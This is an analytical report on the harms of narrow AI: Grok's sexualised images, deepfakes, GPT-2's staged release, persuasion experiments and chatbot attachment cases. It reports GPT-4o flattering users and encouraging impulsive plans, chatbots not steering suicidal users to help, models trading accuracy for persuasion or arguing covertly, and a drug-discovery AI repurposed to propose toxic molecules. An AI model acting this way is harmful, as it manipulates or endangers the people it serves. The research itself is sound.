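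An AI tool classified the images. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson who described the sample as manually reviewed, which should have removed some mistakes. Any remaining mistakes would affect the smaller figure most. If the tool had wrongly flagged one image in a thousand as showing a child, that would account for 20 of the 101.

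Conger and colleagues reached a lower total of 1.8 million. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised pictures of women. Their total is lower partly because it leaves out men and children and covers two fewer days. They also meant it to be conservative.

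A third group, the research organisation AI Forensics, examined a separate set of more than 20,000 images. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 43%, close to the *Times* figure. The three groups used different methods, so it's unlikely that any was very wrong about what Grok was producing. But they all counted images, and nobody knows how many different people the images showed.

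### After the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok from 19 February to 27 March, when X's restrictions were already in force. Their software visited Grok's page of public replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. In 50,041 of these, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One researcher read all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images.

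In 57 of the confirmed cases, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Without these cases, the share is 2.94%. So users who asked Grok to sexualise a real person nearly always chose somebody else, although the wording of a request can't prove that the other person hadn't agreed.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | sexualised images of anyone, including swimwear | 65% of images |
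| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | published 5 January | images with people in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | about 3% of conversations with an image |

The table's figures of 65% and 3% don't show whether X's restrictions reduced the abuse, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and have no figures from before the restrictions. Some abuse clearly continued. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users told it that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

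About 81% of the people targeted in the confirmed cases appeared to be women. Roughly 23% were private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model that classified targets as celebrities, private individuals and so on was right only 52% of the time.

Fontana and colleagues also cite interviews with 75 people about sexual abuse involving images, which found lasting harms such as isolation and damaged relationships. The interviews date from 2021, before tools like Grok existed. A fake differs from a stolen photograph, but people who see it may not know it is fake.

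### Abuse images of children

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% increase understates the change because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 to about 1,052.

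These figures leave out video. *Harm without limits* gives a total of 8,029 for 2025 because it includes 3,443 videos. The IWF had found 13 videos in 2024.

Such a count gives only a minimum for how much illegal material people have made, since nobody reports what stays on a private computer. It also depends on where and how hard the analysts look, so doubling the time they spend searching for AI images could double the count even if nobody made more. Extra searching is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443, but a threefold rise in images is harder to interpret. The IWF notes that AI material is still a fairly small share of all the abuse material it deals with.

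The British service Report Remove helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet. By early October 2026, it had received 420 reports that year from children who believed the image was fake or had been altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). These numbers also depend on how many children know about the service and dare to use it.

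The IWF's count is not comparable with CCDH's 23,000, which is an estimate that could be several thousand too high and uses a broader definition than the legal one. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) nevertheless describes the figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The IWF was more careful to distinguish illegal images from others. In early January, it said it had found clearly illegal images on the dark web whose makers claimed to have used Grok, but by then it had seen nothing clearly illegal from Grok on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026).

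### Fraud

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or sound recording of a real person, faked with AI. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after mistaking deepfakes on a video call for senior colleagues.

More often, the fake appears in an advertisement. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced that it had preliminarily found that Meta failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In some of these, AI-made or altered footage suggests that a public figure has grown rich from an investment. People who click may reach a fraudulent page that asks for their payment details. The Commission found millions of scam advertisements, which users in the EU had seen billions of times. Meta can still contest the findings.

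Those totals cover scams of every kind, so they don't show how much of the fraud depends on AI. A scam advertisement can also appear on a screen without defrauding anyone. Criminals used celebrities' photographs and made-up quotations long before they could produce fake recordings of the celebrities speaking.

Even in the Arup case, it is hard to judge how much the deepfake added to what a fraudster could already do. Between 2013 and 2015, one man took more than $100 million from Facebook and Google with nothing more advanced than emails and false invoices. Deepfakes can get around a common precaution, which is to check a suspicious email by speaking to the apparent sender. That could matter a great deal to a family that trusts a voice on the telephone, but it is difficult to separate the losses caused by the fake itself from those caused by the rest of the fraud.

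### Politicians and elections

Political deepfakes can humiliate politicians or mislead voters, and the evidence of humiliation is clearer. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found the names of four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members.

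The figure covers everyone "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but only eight members, all women, had a manipulated image of themselves online at the time. Another 22 had a page under their own name with a link to a nudification tool, often next to their official portrait or biography. Many of the remaining results were traces in search engines, some of which may never have led to a picture. Eight is far fewer than 50, but a page that offers strangers a tool for making fake nudes of a named politician is a threat even if nobody has used it yet.

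Showing that a deepfake has changed votes is much harder. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost by about five percentage points. Some commentators blamed the recording, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the defeat. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who heard the recording with similar people who did not.

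In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won easily, even though his name was not on the ballot and supporters had to write it in. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London studied elections held since the start of 2023 and reported in May 2024 that they saw no clear sign that AI had changed a result. A small effect could still decide a very close election without anyone being able to prove it. The New Hampshire calls also used sound, so they are little evidence about the effect of fake pictures.

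### The model, the platform and the user

Musk held users responsible for illegal images, saying they would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded the images. An admission of "lapses in safeguards" appeared on Grok's account, but the chatbot often generates that account's posts, so they don't reliably show what the company accepts.

Users carry much of the blame, since somebody chose to make each request. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues studied, the confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for 20% of the cases. But 669 users appeared only once, and they made up 44% of the cases. Banning repeat offenders would have prevented at most about half of the abuse. Making it a little harder may be enough to stop people who try it once because it is easy.

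The sudden rise in Grok's output at New Year suggests that much depended on the platform. Output grew fourteenfold because of Musk's posts and the new editing tools, and there is no reason to think the underlying model became much more intelligent that week. Output then fell when X started charging, although the model was no less capable.

X also did little to prepare. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers reported some pictures to X as nudity without consent and others as breaches of copyright. X soon removed the pictures reported for copyright but left those reported as nudity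 online for all three weeks of the test.

Outsiders have had trouble checking whether things have improved. X refused to give Fontana and colleagues data for their study, and Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked his organisation's research.

Better safeguards would have stopped many of these images, but they are not simple to build. Most of the abusive requests that Fontana and colleagues found combined several changes, some of which would look harmless alone. A filter that searches only for explicit words would miss these requests. An effective filter would have to check the photograph, the request and the likely result together.

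Safeguards on one platform can't stop people from going elsewhere. According to Shultz and colleagues, most sexual deepfakes of politicians are on small sites, often outside the EU, and anyone can download some image models and run them without a filter. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced many times that number of sexualised images in under two weeks, although a video takes more work than an image and many of Grok's images were milder.

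This division of responsibility also makes the law harder to apply. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert, it concluded that it had no jurisdiction in this case over xAI, which made the model. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by October the regulator still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission hasn't finished its investigation either, though an EU ban on nudification tools has just taken effect.

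The model's ability still matters, because a generator that couldn't keep a face recognisable would be useless for this kind of abuse. Better video generators probably also partly explain the jump in the IWF's count of videos. But the generators improved at a single skill, and none of the harm required a machine that reasons better than a person.

Image generators have mostly harmed individual people. The harm is serious and very widespread, but it has not caused anything like a pandemic or the collapse of a government. Someone has to request each fake image, so the total harm grows with the number of people who use the tool and the number who see the results. A mediocre generator on a popular social network can therefore do more damage than an excellent one that few people can use.

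## What harm did early language models do, and do stronger ones do more?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared people might misuse it. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). As with image generators, a person would choose the aim and use the model to produce the material.

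GPT-2, which counts as narrow AI here, was weak by today's standards. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

### The staged release of GPT-2

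OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months so that people could study each version before the next one came out. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. During those months, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
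| February | 124 million | n/a |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Each of the last two steps roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 to the score and the second only 0.19. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the largest version.

Many language researchers thought OpenAI's caution was misplaced. A day after the announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back only to attract attention.

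In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plans. When it published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no actual case. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and for most of those nine months the public had only the weaker versions to misuse.

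OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages looks better now than it did to its critics, although GPT-2 itself gave little cause for alarm. OpenAI had named the right kinds of misuse, and by 2023 a propaganda site was using a later OpenAI model for one of them. The delay probably prevented little harm, since OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but it did set a precedent. OpenAI judged staged release worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that some experts still recommended it four years later. Staged release only works if the developer can keep the model secret between stages. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

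### Did people believe the text?

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested whether GPT-2's writing could pass for a journalist's. They used a *New York Times* story about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. Some readers saw the real story, while others saw its first one or two sentences followed by GPT-2's continuation. They tested three sizes of the model, with about 500 people for each.

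In *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, readers were largely unable to tell the AI's text from a person's, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. The first result needs some qualification because the researchers had thrown out the worst stories, as a propagandist would, including one in the appendix that changed subject from North Korea to an Easter cake. One of the researchers, Brundage, also worked for OpenAI, which had provided early access to the model.

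The second result is less comforting than it sounds, because an experiment that measures changes of opinion would miss other effects that propagandists want. A Brookings article on the same research points out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation during the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them. Other propagandists only want to produce so much noise that people stop listening.

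OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University tested it on six disinformation tasks, such as rewriting a news story to give it a slant. In one experiment, people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and a human had selected. These readers were twice as likely to oppose American sanctions on China as people who had not seen the messages.

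Giovanni Spitale and colleagues (2023) showed 697 people in five countries true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those written by people. They were also slightly worse at spotting falsehoods from GPT-3, scoring 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for falsehoods written by people. Most participants recognised most of the false tweets, whoever had written them.

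The most careful of these studies, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-3 with real propaganda in a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that Iran or Russia probably backed, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. Each person read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US-Mexico border wall. They also answered for the four topics they hadn't read about, which showed how many people agreed without reading an article.

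| What people had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, after a fluent English speaker improved the instructions | 46.4% |
| the original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, improved instructions and the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3 alone was almost as persuasive as the propagandists, and with a little human help it seemed to be more persuasive. The figure for GPT-3 with human help is probably too high, though, because the researchers chose the "best" articles by how they had performed in the survey, and some will have done well by luck. The original propaganda was also a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. And people answered right after reading, on topics few of them knew much about, so the survey doesn't show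 how many would have believed the claim a month later.

These experiments all tested single pieces of text from models that companies have long since replaced, and the participants could not argue back. They still show that a model needs little ability to produce passable propaganda.

### A propaganda site before and after GPT-3

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a site that looked like an American news outlet but was part of a Russian influence operation and had invented journalists. Its operators mostly copied articles from elsewhere word for word until 20 September 2023, when they began using an AI model to rewrite them.

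The operators revealed that they were using a language model by publishing some of its notes. One article had a note attributing it to OpenAI's GPT-3, though language models are often wrong about which version they are. Other notes contained the model's instructions, which included favouring Donald Trump and taking a cynical tone about NATO. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

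Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. It had slowed down in the two months before the change, so to avoid exaggerating the effect, the researchers compared the new rate with the busier period before the slowdown. In a survey, readers found the rewritten articles as persuasive as the old ones.

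The researchers also report that the site's articles covered a wider range of topics. Their score for this rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it measures how many topics each article mixes, which is only indirect evidence about the site as a whole. Clearer evidence is that the operators no longer had to rely on a few fiercely partisan sites, because they could take neutral reports from mainstream outlets and have the AI add the slant.

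Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed at the site in the same week, so the AI may not account for the whole increase. The operation's invented stories also did more harm than the extra text. DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen of them, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story, including members of the US Congress. The AI's articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. The AI gave the operators modest uplift by letting them do more of what they could already do.

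### Attachment and bad advice

A chatbot can also harm its user without anyone intending it. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had taken his own life after confiding in a chatbot on an app called Chai for about six weeks. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. The chatbot wrote as if it were a jealous lover, and when he spoke of sacrificing himself so that AI could save the planet, it didn't steer him towards help.

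The conversations and the death are established. His widow believes he would still be alive if he had never used the chatbot, but he was already in distress, and nobody can know what he would have done without it.

The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3. One of the app's founders told the magazine *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame the original model, because his own company had tuned it to be more emotional, fun and engaging.

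Later cases involve GPT-4o, a far more capable model that OpenAI introduced in 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to it within days because the model had started flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company explained that it had given more weight in training to answers users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes reward agreement. OpenAI has thus admitted the flattery, but no one has established that it contributed to anyone's death.

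In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that GPT-4o made him dependent on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it can't have contributed to his death. The lawsuit blames the design of GPT-4o more generally. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four over suicides and three over delusions and other psychological harm that GPT-4o had allegedly caused.

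OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure doesn't measure harm done by the chatbot, because many people have such thoughts without ever using one. But with so many vulnerable users, even rare failures can affect many people.

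In all these cases the alleged fault is poor judgement. The chatbot allegedly agreed when it should have objected, and kept the conversation going when it should have sent the person to somebody else. A friend with ordinary good sense would have done better. People will also confide in a program that isn't clever. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned users' statements into questions, and was dismayed at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

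Greater ability could reduce this danger or increase it. A stronger model can remember more about a user and make a more convincing companion, but it may also be better at recognising a crisis. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Some of that improvement came from training aimed at such conversations, so greater ability can't explain all of it. Users also don't always want the better model. When OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many people objected that the company quickly brought the old one back for paying customers.

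### Are stronger models more persuasive?

AI is much more persuasive in conversation than in the single articles that Kreps and Goldstein tested. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

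Larger models were more persuasive on average. The trend fits a simple formula:

Extra persuasion = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ ÷ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computation used to train the smaller and the larger model, and the result is in points on the 100-point scale. Ten times as much computation adds 1.59 points, and a hundred times as much adds about 3.2.

How a company trains a model after its initial training can affect persuasiveness more than size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. By the formula, gaining that much from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had further trained in their own ways.

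The researchers also made a small model more persuasive. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, normally changed opinions by about 6 points. They then had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect to about 9 points, as much as one version of GPT-4o. The finding suggests that a compute threshold would miss some persuasive systems, although the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to pick its replies.

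The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Deliberate lying didn't seem to help, since one model that they told to make things up was no more persuasive than before.

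Some earlier findings no longer hold for newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state fees at state colleges, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An older chatbot had been only as persuasive as such advertisements. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns.

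Chen and colleagues also found that persuasiveness doesn't simply follow general ability. Grok 4 did very well on a difficult exam covering many subjects but was the least persuasive of the four models in their second experiment. The same methods also didn't work for every model. Instructions to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

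### Better than the best human persuaders

AI now also surpasses experts at persuading people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters changed opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI changed them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the main experiments was clearly better than the AI.

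The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

The AI normally sent 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the debaters who had studied it. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

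So the models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information rather than by finding cleverer arguments. Their speed is an advantage like those Karnofsky attributes to a workforce of AIs no smarter than people. Speed isn't enough, though, because GPT-2 could also write quickly but would have filled its replies with nonsense. A persuasive model needs enough knowledge and coherence to make dozens of relevant claims, but it doesn't seem to need better judgement than a person. The claims don't even have to be true, since participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

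The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

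Persuasion can also correct false beliefs, so it isn't harmful in itself. Across nine trials, conversations with AI clearly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The danger depends on who chooses the position the model argues for.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what people fear, which is a company secretly instructing its chatbot to influence users. They built their own chatbot service, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The participants then fell at random into three groups:

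- One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- Another had an ordinary chatbot.
- The last had an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the open effect was 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), about ten times the covert effect of 0.034.

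Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the message, they divided the average effect by the increase in the share who received it:

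0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Even those people moved only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. A brief remark in a chat about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. In the covert conversations, the sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open ones.

The covert chatbot's result reflects a lack of opportunity rather than ability. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, both far stronger than GPT-3, and in a separate test each changed opinions on basic income a great deal in one open conversation. Pushing harder in the covert service would have made the chatbot easier to detect. Even with the restrained version, participants were more likely to find the service biased and less willing to recommend it.

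A determined company might still do better than the researchers did by training a model to persuade, instead of only giving it instructions, and by trying for years rather than weeks. The participants also knew they were in a study. But Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect the effect to be smaller on more divisive subjects. Opportunities to sway an election are also rare at present. In the last week of September 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

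## Could a narrow system cause a catastrophe?

Image generators and early language models have mostly harmed people one at a time. According to Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, systems with a narrow range of skills could do harm on a far larger scale. Such systems could be dangerous without being clever, as a toddler with a gun is. A malicious expert who wanted a new biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities, not AGI, and a damaging cyberattack would not require AGI either.

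Because AI's abilities are uneven, Transformer expects the first harms to whole societies to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre at everything else. It therefore considers it a mistake to dismiss every catastrophic risk along with AGI. People who doubt that AGI is coming often do this, because AGI is hard to define and can seem a long way off.

This argument is more convincing as a reason not to wait for AGI than as a claim about narrow AI. One of the article's examples, GPT-4o's flattery, involves a general-purpose chatbot. The models that broke into AISI's hardest test network are also general-purpose, so they don't show that a single skill is enough to cause a catastrophe.

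A toddler can shoot someone only if somebody else has made a gun and left it within reach. A narrow system likewise relies on people to do whatever it can't, so how dangerous it is depends on how much they have to do.

### Superhuman but harmless

Computers have played chess better than any person for about two decades, and the worst result has been cheating at tournaments. Stockfish produces only chess moves, which are useless outside a game, so making it a thousand times better would only improve those moves.

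AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also far surpasses people at its task. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and researchers have used them to look for new drug targets for diseases such as malaria, according to *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine*. A predicted shape is harmless by itself, but AlphaFold is closer to being dangerous than Stockfish because viruses and toxins contain proteins, and related models can design new proteins.

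A mediocre system in a dangerous field may therefore deserve more attention than a brilliant one in a harmless field. Knowing that a system surpasses people in one field is little help in judging its danger unless we also know what somebody could do with its output.

### Dangers that don't need a general agent

Several large dangers would remain even if AI systems never became agents with general abilities. Some people expect ordinary precautions to deal with only a few of them.

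Manipulation is one way a narrow system could cause a catastrophe. A system could become very good at it because millions of people can provide feedback, the task is fairly self-contained, and human psychology changes too slowly for the training data to go out of date. Somebody might use such a system to manipulate a handful of powerful people, or to spread weaker propaganda to everyone. Politicians would have a strong personal interest in outlawing the targeted kind, and software might learn to detect it, much as filters catch spam. Propaganda is harder to ban. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion had only a small effect, which is mildly reassuring, though a dictator could control far more of what people read than one chatbot does. AI could also make apps more addictive, but that would probably be a public health problem rather than a catastrophe.

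Totalitarian control is harder to guard against. Dictators need police, soldiers and informers, who may refuse orders. If AI did the work of these people, a much smaller group could stay in power, perhaps permanently. Laws against mass surveillance would help, but only in countries whose governments obey them.

AI could also make war between great powers more likely. Nuclear states deter one another partly because each could still strike back after an attack, and missile submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy in a first strike. Software that reliably found submarines could weaken this deterrence, even if it could do nothing but interpret sensor data.

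Finally, one AI system might run a service that everybody depends on, such as the electricity grid, and a single bug could then shut that service down. Optimists think normal engineering will handle this, especially since people already distrust AI. One reply is that financial markets are fragile in this way, and automated trading has already caused sudden crashes.

People usually improve ordinary precautions after something goes wrong. This approach works for spam and power cuts, but not if the first failure is a catastrophe.

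### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the secret or confiscated all the glass, and a few people would have used the bomb out of hatred, for blackmail or just to see what happened.

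Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

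He describes four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of the table suggests where narrow AI might fit.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's illustration | Possible role of narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | the glass-and-battery bomb | a tool that makes dangerous pathogens much easier to design |
| Powerful states gain a reason to attack | submarines that an enemy can track | the tracking software |
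| Many people each gain from doing slight damage | much worse global warming | companies that each remove a little human oversight |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | a physics experiment that destroys the planet | a widely used system with an undetected fault |

A technology can be a "black ball", one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, without being intelligent. One way this can happen is if the technology is both easy to make and very destructive. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

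Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Grey and Segerie (2025) set a lower threshold in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where they call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of people but humanity could eventually recover. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a 2025 exercise in which senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with the help of AI. The pandemic caused 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. It infected about 10% of the world's population but killed under 1%, so it would reach Grey and Segerie's threshold and fall far short of Bostrom's.

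Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A reader's comment on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom’s new paper)* points out that his urn metaphor makes disaster sound more inevitable than he claims. People can choose which technologies to develop first, and they may develop a defence before the weapon exists.

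His proposed protection is also alarming. He thinks that stopping every individual from using an easy weapon of mass destruction would require constant surveillance everywhere. That surveillance would give a would-be dictator the same tools that make AI-assisted totalitarianism worrying.

### Molecules and viruses designed by AI

Biology and chemistry are the best fields for testing whether narrow AI could be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, because specialist models there already design things that people can make.

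In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had a program that proposed new drugs and normally avoided toxic ones. They had it look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, on a 2015 Mac, it produced about 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the program predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known weapons.

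The researchers published their account in 2022 and called the experience a "wake-up call". They had worked in the field for decades without thinking about misuse. The program had no general intelligence and was doing almost exactly what it normally did.

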